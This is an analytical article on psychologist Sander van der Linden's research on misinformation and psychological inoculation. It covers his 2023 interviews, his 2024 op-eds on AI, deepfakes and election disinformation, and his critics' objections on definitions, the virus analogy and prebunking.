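# Sander van der Linden's talks, interviews and op-eds on misinformation and AI

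## Psychological inoculation and the interviews for Foolproof in 2023

Sander van der Linden is a Dutch social psychologist who studies why people believe false and misleading claims and how they can learn to resist them. He is Professor of Social Psychology in Society at the University of Cambridge and directs its Social Decision-Making Lab. He earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics, held posts at Yale and Princeton, and moved to Cambridge in 2016. The Nazis killed most of his mother's family, and he traces his interest in propaganda to learning about this as a child. *Foolproof*, his book for general readers, appeared in Britain in February 2023 and in the United States a month later, and won that year's book prize from the British Psychological Society. In it, he argues that people can build resistance to misinformation much as they do to a disease, by first being exposed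 to a weakened form of it.

*Foolproof* came out eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to a mass audience. Van der Linden has since become a regular commentator on AI and on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of things that never happened. His University of Cambridge staff page, *Professor Sander van der Linden*, now lists both among his research interests. Neither was in the 2023 biography that accompanied a podcast interview, Stats + Stories' *Misinformation Immunization*, which listed mostly topics such as fake news, conspiracy theories and polarization.

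### How inoculation works

On that podcast van der Linden defined misinformation as anything false or misleading, including honest mistakes. He used "disinformation" for misinformation that someone spreads to deceive or do harm. The word "misleading" makes the first definition much broader. One of his stock examples, which he also gave in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), is a Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. The doctor did die, but nobody had evidence at the time that the vaccine was the cause, and the story became very prominent in anti-vaccination groups. He told the magazine that studies putting fake news at about one per cent of the news count only wholly fabricated stories, and that the larger problem is slanted news built around a grain of truth.

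Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. Van der Linden thinks it is worth doing but limited, because a falsehood is hard to remove from memory and because repetition makes a claim feel truer even to people who know it is wrong (psychologists call this illusory truth). Prebunking, the everyday name for psychological inoculation, means giving people a warning and an explanation before they encounter the false claim. Van der Linden told The Big Story, a Canadian podcast, that people who dislike medical terms may prefer this name. He takes the medical comparison literally. Epidemiologists model an outbreak by sorting people into the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and he holds that the same models describe how a falsehood spreads through a social network, though some other researchers reject this claim.

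Psychological inoculation theory dates from the 1960s, when stories of brainwashed prisoners from the Korean War were still fresh. The American psychologist William McGuire wondered whether soldiers would have resisted better if they had first been exposed to a milder form of propaganda. Van der Linden came across this work as a graduate student, according to an autumn 2023 WIRED UK profile that UAEH, a Mexican university, reposted. McGuire summed up his findings in a 1970 magazine article titled "A Vaccine for Brainwash", as Christie Aschwanden recounts in Undark's *Book Review* (2023).

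In van der Linden's version, the procedure starts with a warning that somebody may be about to manipulate you. He told Daisy Yuhas in *There's a Psychological 'Vaccine' against Misinformation* that people are not normally on their guard, and that the warning makes them more sceptical. Next they see the weakened dose, an example of the manipulation that is too mild or silly to persuade anyone. It comes with a refutation, which explains what is wrong with the example and how to recognise the same manipulation later. Without the refutation, the procedure would just show people misinformation. On The Big Story, van der Linden called refuting the dose in advance the crucial part and said that people who describe his method sometimes leave it out.

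His favourite illustration comes from a set of short animated videos that his lab made with Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. One video is about the false dilemma, in which a speaker presents two options as the only ones. Jigsaw had noticed that extremists on YouTube often used this technique, for example by claiming that either you join ISIS or you are not a good Muslim.

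The video opens with the warning. The dose is a scene from the Star Wars film *Revenge of the Sith*. Anakin Skywalker, who is about to become the villain Darth Vader, tells his mentor Obi-Wan Kenobi, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy." The refutation explains that Obi-Wan is trying to keep Anakin from going over to the dark side, and that disagreeing with Anakin does not make him an enemy. Obi-Wan points out the fallacy when he replies, "Only a Sith deals in absolutes." Google wanted neutral material in its advertising slots, and a quarrel between two film characters would not offend viewers of any political persuasion.

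CREST, a British centre for security research, published an extract from the book in which van der Linden describes the tests. In randomised trials, some people watched an inoculation video and others watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated a series of posts, including one asking why Americans should help illegal immigrants when they should be helping the homeless. Those who had seen the inoculation video were better at picking out the manipulative posts and less willing to share them. The team then bought advertising space on YouTube, reached about 5 million views, and gave viewers a quiz within a day. Viewers' ability to spot the technique rose by about 5 to 10 per cent.

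The videos had a real effect even amid the distractions of YouTube, though van der Linden acknowledged that it was smaller than in the lab. The quiz measured only whether people could recognise a technique an average of about 18 hours later, not what they went on to believe or share. The effect fades within weeks or months unless people get a reminder, which he calls a booster. Researchers still disagree about how much prebunking achieves outside such tests. Google later ran prebunking campaigns in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, but YouTube never showed the videos to everyone in slots that viewers cannot skip, as van der Linden had hoped.

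### One claim or a whole technique

His first inoculation study dealt with a single claim, made in a petition circulating on Facebook that was supposedly signed by 30,000 scientists who doubted that humans were warming the climate. Its makers had copied the letterhead of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the signatories included Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls. Van der Linden's team warned participants that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics on climate change, and explained to some of them in detail what was wrong with the petition. Participants who got only the warning raised their estimates of the agreement among climate scientists by about 6.5 percentage points, and those who also got the details raised theirs by about 13.

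Van der Linden calls this fact-based inoculation. It is hard to use on a large scale because someone has to write a separate prebunk for each hoax, as he explains in *Worried About Misinformation?* (van der Linden, 2023). He wrote the article for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds some of his work.

Van der Linden's lab turned to technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation in any context. Examples include the Star Wars video and Bad News, an online game in which the player runs a fake news business and practises six techniques: discrediting critics, playing on emotion, polarizing groups, impersonating experts or official bodies, floating conspiracy theories, and trolling. He told David Robson (2023), in *If misinformation does behave like a virus*, that "you can't fact-check everything" and that training in techniques protects against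 a broader range of falsehoods. After playing, people rated fake headlines about half a point less reliable on a seven-point scale, a change Aschwanden called modest. Van der Linden described the gain to Yuhas as about 20 to 25 per cent, but didn't explain what it was a percentage of.

The choice between the two approaches matters for AI because training in techniques should carry over to machine-written text without much change. A false dilemma is the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Deepfakes fit less well, since a realistic video of an event that never took place may contain no bad argument for the viewer to catch. Impersonation is the closest of the six techniques, and by it van der Linden mostly meant people posing as experts or news outlets.

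### How often AI came up

AI did not come up in much of the 2023 publicity for the book. Yuhas's interview appeared in Scientific American on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. She asked him seven questions, the last about how he stayed optimistic, and neither of them mentioned AI. It is also absent from Robson's interview in May and the WIRED UK profile in the autumn. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Foolproof* (2023), a write-up of a discussion evening in February, mentions language models once, as something that some of his fellow polarization researchers work on.

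The Templeton article of 4 April is more revealing than any of these, because van der Linden wrote it himself, without an interviewer choosing the topics. He covered the climate petition, the YouTube videos, the trouble with deleting posts one by one, and radicalization. Four months after ChatGPT's release, he could still give a full account of online misinformation and its remedy without mentioning AI.

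The Columbia Journalism Review's interviewer asked on 15 June, in the last of four questions, what could be done about the new type of fake news that people feared from tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Van der Linden answered in just under 200 words. He first said that his lab had needed false headlines that no participant could have seen before, so it had a language model write hundreds of them from conspiracy theories. He found the output remarkably convincing. He called the model ChatGPT, but it was GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. The lab used the headlines in its Misinformation Susceptibility Test, in which people judge headlines as real or fake, and this led him to say that AI could be part of the solution as well as part of the problem. He added that ChatGPT was also good at writing prebunks and could produce accurate content in bulk. He turned to misuse only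 at the end, saying that there would always be a race with people who use the tools to deceive, and that this was a reason to think about prevention.

This answer is strikingly cheerful for a question about a threat. Its only evidence is one anecdote, which does show that even an old model could write plausible false headlines. Van der Linden did not discuss whether such headlines would fool or reach more people than human-written ones, and he offered no test of ChatGPT's prebunks.

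The American Psychological Association's podcast, Speaking of Psychology, also covered the subject. The description of its episode *Stopping the spread of misinformation, with Sander van der Linden, PhD* lists the effect of AI on misinformation last, after why people are vulnerable, how much misinformation they see, how it spreads and how inoculation works. The show notes for another podcast episode on the book, Brain Science's *"Foolproof" with Sander van der Linden*, cover illusory truth, conspiracy theories and the games at some length but don't mention AI.

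Van der Linden brought up AI twice on Stats + Stories, both times unprompted. When the host, Rosemary Pennington, asked what makes misinformation more potent now than in ancient Rome, he talked about speed and then microtargeting, which means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. He then said that AI-generated images and deepfakes make it harder to tell true from false, before turning to the volume of content. At the end, while explaining why he remained an optimist, he said that AI-generated content and deepfakes posed challenges and that things would get more difficult. Each mention lasted a sentence or two, and he cited no study and gave no estimate of the danger's timing or size.

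### AI and deepfakes in the book

*Foolproof* has little more on AI. In Kara.Reviews' *Review of Foolproof*, a teacher who uses Bad News in class reports that van der Linden touches on deepfakes but does not mention generative AI like ChatGPT, probably because the book went to press slightly too early. She wonders whether large amounts of AI-generated text would change his recommendations.

*Foolproof* covers machine learning in most depth in its seventh chapter, on microtargeting. In *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, an extract from the chapter, van der Linden describes meeting Aleksandr Kogan in a Cambridge pub in August 2016, about a year and a half before Kogan made worldwide headlines for supplying Facebook data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He then asks whether such data can sway anyone. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell had trained a model on the Facebook "likes"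 of about 58,000 volunteers. It predicted their politics with 85 per cent accuracy and their personality much less well, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. With about 300 likes, though, it predicted a person's personality more accurately than their spouse did.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee persuasion, so van der Linden turns to experiments. In a cosmetics campaign on Facebook, advertisements matched to extraverts' personality produced 117 purchases, against 62 for mismatched ones. Dutch researchers built an imitation social network, used an algorithm to identify 75 introverts and 81 extraverts, and showed them an advertisement for a green party. Intentions to vote for the party were about 35 per cent higher when the wording suited the reader's personality. Van der Linden calls this clear causal evidence that political microtargeting works, at least in a semi-realistic setting.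 That is a strong conclusion to draw from 156 people's voting intentions, without data on how they voted. The machine's role in this work is to choose the audience, while people still write the advertisements.

The faked videos in the book are also of an older kind that didn't need AI. Van der Linden himself retweeted one, supposedly of a Mars landing, that was spliced together from footage of real landings. Another looks like grainy security-camera footage of men on a motorcycle approaching children playing cricket. He describes it in The Page 99 Test's *Sander van der Linden's Foolproof* (2023) and links it to several deaths.

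Journalists covering van der Linden's work had already written about deepfakes before 2023. *In the Media*, the press list on the website of his Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, includes an October 2019 Financial Times article on new tools against deepfakes and a Forbes piece from a year earlier with a headline about whether a quotation came from Donald Trump or an AI algorithm. The list has some thirty entries for 2023, and none of their headlines mentions AI or deepfakes.

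## Three op-eds on AI and the elections of 2024

On 22 January 2024, WIRED ran an article by van der Linden under a headline warning that AI-generated fake news was coming to an election near you. AI, a side topic in his interviews the year before, was now the whole subject. He based his argument on three studies and the falling cost of microtargeting. He predicted that there would be more deepfakes in 2024, that voters would probably not notice the AI-made misinformation they saw, and that governments would seriously limit or even ban AI in political campaigns. If they didn't, he predicted, AI would undermine democratic elections.

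Over the next 24 days he co-wrote two more op-eds about the same elections. One doesn't mention AI, and the other has a few sentences about it.

### The evidence in WIRED

Van der Linden began with his lab's Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), which used fake headlines generated by GPT-2. He reported that 41 per cent of Americans believed "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins" and 46 per cent believed "Government Officials Have Manipulated Stock Prices to Hide Scandals". The published poll results, *Misinformation Susceptibility* (2023), give 42 per cent for the vaccine headline. This difference is trivial, and how the headlines were chosen for the test matters more.

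To build the test in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) fed items from existing questionnaires on conspiracy beliefs and misleading headlines into GPT-2, used it to generate thousands more, and removed duplicates and irrelevant items. Adding real headlines from outlets such as Pew Research and Reuters brought the pool to 413. Four misinformation researchers sorted these into real and fake, which left 289 headlines, and another round of expert selection left 100, of which 44 were fake. The team then tested these on 409 Americans and kept ten fake and ten real headlines that separated good judges from poor ones and ranged from easy to hard.

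GPT-2 wrote the fake headlines, but people picked the few used in the test. The team wanted some hard ones, and the stock-price headline was the hardest of the ten fakes in that trial. It later fooled 46 per cent of a national sample, which is roughly what one would expect, and we can infer little from that result about GPT-2's typical output.

The answer format also inflates the figures. The 1,516 Americans in the April 2023 poll had to call each headline real or fake, with no option for "don't know", so someone guessing at random would "believe" half the fakes. Respondents also often mistook real headlines for fakes. Some 39 per cent rejected one about attitudes to the European Union, and 36 per cent rejected one about Hyatt removing small bottles from hotel bathrooms, presumably in most cases without a firm view on the subject. YouGov, which ran the poll, found that people got 13 of the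 20 headlines right on average and did about equally well on the real and the fake ones.

People's existing opinions also affected which headlines they believed. Sixty per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats believed a fake headline about the government manipulating what people think of genetic engineering. The test contains no fake headlines by human writers, so it can't show whether AI makes misinformation more believable. AI can certainly produce fake headlines quickly. In the University of Cambridge's press release *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, Maertens recalled getting thousands of them in seconds and called it "eye-opening and alarming".

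To compare AI with human writers, van der Linden cited an experiment on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. He wrote that the study appeared in Science, but it appeared in Science Advances, a separate journal from the same publisher. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people to judge tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written some of the tweets, and GPT-3 had written the rest.

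Participants recognised 92 per cent of the human-written false tweets as false, and 89 per cent of GPT-3's. Spitale and colleagues call this effect small. The difference was much larger for accurate tweets, with participants recognising 84 per cent of GPT-3's as true, against 72 per cent of the human-written ones. Van der Linden mentioned only the finding about disinformation.

His claim that people can't tell machine-written text from human text has better support. Participants who had to guess whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet did no better than chance, mostly because they took GPT-3's tweets for human ones. A later paper, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, cites earlier experiments in which readers found AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news. These findings are good evidence that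 AI text can pass unnoticed, but weak evidence that AI will mislead many more voters than human propagandists already do.

### The deepfake of a Dutch politician

For the third study in the WIRED article, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) made a deepfake video of a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democratic party. They used about 25 hours of footage to imitate his lip movements and 12 hours of audio to imitate his voice. In the five-second manipulated part, he seems to joke on television, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." In October 2019 they showed 278 people, about half of them Christians, either the deepfake or the original clip.

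Van der Linden wrote that religious Christian voters who saw the deepfake thought worse of the politician than those in a control group. That result is much less certain than the effect the experiment found across all participants. Overall, those who saw the deepfake gave the politician an average rating of 4.31, against 4.62 for those who saw the original, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

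The supplementary file to *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* breaks the ratings down by prayer and past vote. Christians who prayed at least once a week rated him 4.57 after the deepfake and 4.75 after the original, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Among them, the fall was statistically significant only for those who had also voted for the CDA, at 4.72 against 5.43 (p = 0.04). The whole experiment had only 81 people who prayed that often, so this group must have been small. The p-value is also one-sided, meaning it comes from a test only for a fall. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.07 or 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ratings from people who had not voted for the CDA fell clearly, from 4.54 to 4.12.

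Newer research gives the general claim better support. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues including Dobber, followed participants in the United States and the Netherlands over three waves. The researchers found that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. PsyPost covered the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. It's less clear that the video format causes the harm. Another study, covered in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, found that amateur deepfakes could deceive people but might not work any better than the same misinformation in plain text.

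### AI in the co-written op-eds

Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, which van der Linden co-wrote, came out on 30 January, eight days after the WIRED article. It also opens with the elections and the four billion people due to vote in them, but it blames only people and does not mention AI, even as a tool they might use. Its main example is Covid-19 vaccines, which Republican politicians and conservative networks routinely tried to discredit. It criticises the Republican congressman Jim Jordan for his campaign against misinformation researchers and notes that Meta, Google, Twitter and Amazon had cut the staff who dealt with misinformation.

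The other op-ed, *Disinformation threatens global elections*, appeared in The Conversation on 15 February. In it, van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) argue that disinformation is definable and can sway elections. McIntyre is a philosopher who has written about what he calls a war on truth. The op-ed has two short paragraphs on AI, one about microtargeted advertisements written by language models and the other about deepfakes. In the latter, they write that people are bad at spotting deepfakes and that deepfakes influence attitudes "among a small target group". They link to the same Amsterdam experiment and describe it more accurately than the WIRED article did.

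Most of the op-ed's other examples do not depend on recent AI. They include Donald Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen and the misleading advertisements that millions of Black Americans received in 2016. The fake video it describes didn't need AI either. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia planned to film a staged atrocity with actors and a script, and President Biden spoiled the plan by making the intelligence public. Van der Linden and colleagues present Biden's disclosure as prebunking on a global scale, but concede that Russia found another pretext for the invasion.

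The op-eds do not show that van der Linden changed his mind about AI between January and February, since he had co-authors and each piece argued a different point. But within a month he described the threat to the same elections with AI as the main concern, with AI as a minor concern, and without mentioning AI, so his general case about disinformation evidently did not depend on it.

### How many people can an AI-written advertisement persuade?

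In WIRED, van der Linden argued that microtargeting used to be expensive because someone had to write hundreds of versions of a message to find out what worked on whom. A chatbot can now write them for almost nothing. He is right about the cost of production, but whether these messages change anyone's mind is a separate question. According to the op-ed in The Conversation, at least several thousand of every 100,000 people targeted can be persuaded.

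The number comes from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Lewandowsky co-wrote both the paper and the op-ed. The studies deal with a single personality trait, openness to experience, which is roughly a liking for the new over the familiar. The researchers scored each participant's openness with a questionnaire. A language model scored each advertisement by how much its text should appeal to open people. They then put both scores on a common scale of standard deviations from the average (z) and took the gap between them:

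mismatch = |z(openness of the person) − z(openness of the advertisement)|

In the first two studies, 440 and then 804 people in Britain rated the persuasiveness of ten real political advertisements from Facebook from 1 to 5. Ratings fell as the mismatch grew, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08. For the other two studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote each advertisement in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The researchers used the ten pairs from each model whose versions differed most. The effect of mismatch shrank to −0.01 with GPT-3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. With ChatGPT it was significant at −0.03, but less than half the size of the effect with the original advertisements.

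Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses to show what such effects could mean across a large audience. They counted a person as persuaded if the rating rose past 3, the midpoint of the scale. A perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people than a typical mismatch, and the best possible match persuaded 11,405 more than the worst.

"At least several thousand" is therefore a generous summary, since the lower figure is about two and a half thousand. It also leaves unclear what "persuaded" means here. Suppose a woman would rate a badly matched advertisement 2.98 and a well-matched one 3.02. She would count as persuaded, though her opinion of the advertisement has barely changed and nobody has asked how she will vote. Simchon and colleagues defend using such ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a real but loose correlation, 0.41, between the ratings and people's attitudes or intentions.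 They call their own effects "rather small" and argue that they could still matter in a close election. The op-ed gives the large number without mentioning that the effects are small.

Four months later, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested AI-written messages on political issues more directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave people's personal data to GPT-4, which wrote a message for each person on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones, which suggests that a campaign could skip the personal data and send everyone the same text.

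This doesn't settle the question, because Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages by demographic attributes, not personality, and tried only one model with one way of prompting it. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, published that October, they agreed with two critics that AI might yet make personalized persuasion more effective, and said they expected future experiments to find such an advantage. Their result still weakens the case for the route to harm that van der Linden emphasised. If generic AI messages work about as well, the danger lies in producing competent persuasion cheaply and in bulk, and psychological profiling of the Cambridge Analytica kind adds little.

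A 2025 paper from Lewandowsky's group challenges van der Linden's remedy more than his diagnosis. Simchon and colleagues had proposed alerting people when an advertisement seemed to fit their personality suspiciously well. The follow-up's title gives its result, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Van der Linden could fairly reply that a warning is only the first step of inoculation, and that he has always insisted on refutation as well. But it is hard to see what the refutation would be, since a message that merely suits someone's personality may contain no false dilemma or other trick to expose.

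### How the predictions fared

It was safe to predict more deepfakes. Faked audio had already caused trouble before Slovakia's election in September 2023, and the day before the WIRED article came out, voters in New Hampshire got robocalls imitating President Biden's voice. Bernard (2024) writes in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* that few of the feared harms had occurred so far, and mentions these two cases as exceptions.

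His prediction that voters would not notice is much harder to score. Counting the deepfakes collected from the 2024 campaigns, or judging how good they looked, does not show how many went unnoticed, because a deepfake enters a collection only after somebody recognises it as one. If researchers list 100 deepfakes, there may have been 110 in circulation or 10,000.

The listed fakes don't settle the matter either, because a fact-checker may have exposed a video that most viewers thought was real. To test the prediction, researchers would need to take a random sample of what voters saw, establish where each item came from, and ask the voters what they had thought of it. Experiments such as the one with GPT-3 avoid this problem because the researchers know from the start which items are fake. Their results support van der Linden on short texts, but people may judge tweets in a quiz differently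 from what they see while following an election.

Governments did not do what he expected, at least in the United States, where some states set limits but there was no general ban. News Literacy Matters' *How could AI-generated content impact the 2024 election?* lists five states with laws that banned or restricted deepfakes and other AI-made content in political advertisements: Minnesota, California, Texas, Washington and Michigan. At least 14 others had bills in progress.

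His last prediction was that AI would undermine democratic elections unless it was seriously limited. Most such limits were never adopted, so 2024 was a fair test, and the damage is hard to find. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* reviews the evidence from that year's elections and concludes that people had exaggerated the impact of generative AI. It argues that mass persuasion is difficult, as is reaching the intended audience, and that AI-driven microtargeting had limited effect. People's social and economic circumstances, culture and personal lives, it argues, shape their votes far more than AI-generated content does. Some researchers add that making misinformation cheaper to produce changes little when there is already far more of it online than anyone looks at.

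Van der Linden never defined "undermine", so he could have meant a slow loss of trust in what people see and hear, which would not show up in the results of one election. The op-ed in The Conversation does mention damage to public trust as an indirect harm of disinformation. But if he meant that AI would visibly damage the elections of 2024, which is the plain reading, he was wrong.

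## Objections from critics and interviewers, and van der Linden's replies

Van der Linden's critics mostly dispute ideas he held before he took up AI: that misinformation can be clearly defined and changes what people do, that it resembles a virus, and that prebunking protects people from it. Few have challenged his predictions about AI. Some American politicians have gone further and accused the whole field of misinformation research of censorship.

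### Definition and cause

In January 2024 the polling analyst Nate Silver wrote on X that misinformation "isn't a coherent concept". Van der Linden and colleagues replied a month later in an op-ed for The Conversation, citing a 2023 survey of academic experts. Most of the experts defined misinformation much as van der Linden does, and gave lies, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples.

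The survey shows that researchers share a definition, but not that they can apply it to a new claim while the facts are still uncertain. *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025), an essay from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, gives the example of the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Social media companies moderated it as misinformation for months, and intelligence officials now consider it credible.

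In 2023, van der Linden argued that counts of outright fake news understate the problem. He gave figures in December 2024 in *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, an episode of Undark's podcast Entanglements in which he appeared opposite Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris (Borel and Rothschild, 2024). Both guests accepted that outright fake news makes up about 1 to 5 per cent of the news people consume. Van der Linden said that misleading health content might be 20 or 30 per cent of what people see in their feeds. Silver's complaint has most force here, because somebody has to judge what counts as misleading. A broader definition makes the problem look larger, but it is harder to apply and leaves more room for dispute.

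Borel asked van der Linden whether he might be overestimating the problem, given how hard it is to measure. He answered that the platforms withhold their data, and asked why they would do that if people were seeing such wonderful factual information. The withholding is a good reason to demand the data, but it isn't evidence of what the data contain.

The philosopher Daniel Williams, in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, objects that misinformation often results from a deeper public malaise. Van der Linden and his co-authors replied in an op-ed that it can be both symptom and disease. In 2022 nearly 70 per cent of Republicans still believed that the 2020 election had been stolen from Donald Trump, and they ask how millions could have acquired this belief if Trump had never floated it. This is a strong argument about where one belief came from, but a weaker one about political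 behaviour, because the people who adopted the belief were mostly Trump's supporters already.

They cited a study of people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 as evidence of an effect on votes. Of those who believed no fake news about Hillary Clinton, 89 per cent voted for her in 2016, compared with only 17 per cent of those who believed at least two fake headlines about her. Ohio State University's *Clinton Discusses Recent Ohio State Study* (2019) names the researchers as Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet. The three wrote in The Conversation that YouGov surveyed 1,600 people for them in December 2016, of whom 585 had voted for Obama.

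The gap is enormous, but fake news could have changed no votes at all and the survey could still have produced it. Suppose that 95 per cent of the former Obama voters who liked Clinton voted for her, and 10 per cent of those who disliked her, whatever headlines they believed. People who dislike a politician are readier to believe bad things about her. So suppose also that 93 per cent of those who believed no fake headline liked Clinton, and only 8 per cent of those who believed two or more:

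believed none: 0.93 × 95% + 0.07 × 10% ≈ 89%

believed two or more: 0.08 × 95% + 0.92 × 10% ≈ 17%

These are the published figures, and in this example dislike of Clinton explains both the beliefs and the votes. Gunther and his colleagues tried hard to rule out such explanations, but they could adjust only for what they had asked about. They also asked after the election, when people who had abandoned Clinton had a new reason to believe the worst of her. Skeptical Science's *New Study suggests Fake News won Trump the election* quotes their conclusion that they "cannot prove" belief in fake news caused the defections, though they thought the data strongly suggested an effect.

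The op-ed concedes that the figures don't "necessarily prove" causation. It then cites the misleading advertisements sent to millions of Black voters, but exposure to the ads doesn't show that voters responded to them. The op-ed makes a better argument when it notes that nearly a quarter of elections are decided by less than three percentage points. A small effect could matter in such close elections, though one still has to show that the effect exists.

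Mercier raised the same objection on the podcast. He said that advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytizing all have very small effects, and that he saw no reason for misinformation to be an exception. In his view, people seek out falsehoods that suit what they already want to believe, and the media meet that demand. Van der Linden asked why anyone would have stormed the Capitol without a conspiracy theory about the election. Mercier replied that people in a conflict produce such beliefs spontaneously, and that an authority who supplies the beliefs only saves people the work of inventing them.

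Van der Linden did better on vaccines. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said vaccination rates had not dropped when the media covered it heavily, and van der Linden said they had dropped massively. The programme's fact check found that rates fell in Britain after the paper came out, while Mercier was relying on research about the United States. Reports of vaccine injury rose even there. The British figures are better evidence than the Obama survey because they record what parents did before and after a known event.

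Neither man persuaded the other. Van der Linden said he now wanted to work out which of people's prior beliefs come from earlier false information and which were there all along, and called this a big project. He is right that the answer would settle much of the dispute.

His writing that autumn was more confident. *Misinformation is a threat to society* (van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2024), published on the LSE Impact Blog, argued that misinformation has clear and measurable effects and that playing them down endangers fact-based public debate. He also joined a debate that year in the Chronicle of Higher Education, where competing essays addressed whether academics should study misinformation at all. By contrast, *(Why) is misinformation a problem?* (Adams et al., 2023) had found that no causal link between belief in misinformation and aberrant behaviour had been established.

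### The virus comparison

When Robson interviewed van der Linden for The Psychologist in May 2023, he began by asking in what ways the comparison between misinformation and a virus was apt. Van der Linden pointed to epidemiologists' models and said that conspiracy theories can take over part of a person's thinking much as a virus takes over a host cell. He added, "if misinformation does behave like a virus, then we can also create a vaccine."

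Three British psychologists later criticised that sentence. In *Comparing misinformation to a virus is neither accurate nor useful*, published in The Skeptic, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2024) wrote that the comparison makes everyone sound gullible and in need of treatment. They cited a meta-analysis of 193,282 people in 40 countries, which found that people can generally tell true news from false without training. In their own work, accuracy was as high as 79 per cent, and 67 per cent even when people thought they were guessing. They added that talk of vaccines might put off vaccine sceptics, who may need the help most.

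In his reply, van der Linden, in *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful*, accused them of ignoring the mathematics. For a population of N people, of whom S are susceptible, I infected and R recovered or resistant, the standard form of the best-known model is:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is how readily the infection passes from one person to another, and γ is how quickly infected people stop passing it on. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of new cases that one infected person causes when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak grows when R₀ is above 1. Van der Linden wrote that dozens of studies have found that such models fit social media data very well, and that most platforms have an R₀ above 1 for misinformation. The models can also allow for people who are nearly immune or who need repeated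 exposure, so in his view differences in susceptibility don't invalidate the comparison.

But the equations don't depend on whether what spreads is false. In their rejoinder, *The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke accepted the models as useful descriptions of spread and noted that researchers have fitted similar ones to popular songs and church membership. They quoted Williams, who says the same of jokes, gossip and engaging truths. A model's fit therefore doesn't show that people need to be inoculated against what is spreading. On the unSILOed podcast episode *Inoculating Yourself Against Misinformation*, van der Linden said that misinformation spreads more readily than neutral facts because it is shocking and moralized. That may well be true, but good jokes also spread more readily than neutral facts.

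*The limits of epidemiological models of misinformation* (2025), a later paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, goes further than the three psychologists and argues that the models predict and explain much less than their supporters have claimed.

Van der Linden and the scientist David Robert Grimes used a model of this type in *Misinformation Really Does Spread like a Virus, Epidemiology Shows* (Scientific American, November 2024). They assumed that each exposure to disinformation had a 10 per cent chance of infecting a susceptible person, that debunking was 5 per cent effective, and that prebunking was about twice as effective as debunking. Their graph shows prebunking containing an outbreak that debunking fails to stop. They call the model illustrative, and it does illustrate how a modest individual benefit can add up across a network. But it can't be evidence that prebunking works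 better than debunking, because they assumed that it does.

The three psychologists are also right that "then we can also create a vaccine" doesn't follow, because prebunking could work or fail whether or not misinformation spreads like a virus. Van der Linden has a stronger answer on gullibility, at least for AI. His critics cite accuracy figures for news stories, and he replied that people barely beat chance at identifying deepfakes. This suggests people are vulnerable to realistic fakes, but training people to recognize manipulation techniques is least suited to that kind of misinformation.

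### Whether prebunking works

Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell University, thinks that teaching people to spot manipulation techniques may do more harm than good, because honest sources also use emotional language. In a debate with van der Linden at Harvard in December 2023, he gave the example of the New York Times front page of 24 May 2020, which consisted entirely of the names of people who had died of Covid-19, under a headline calling the deaths "an incalculable loss". The page was accurate, but it probably made people cry, and a reader trained to distrust emotion might trust it less.

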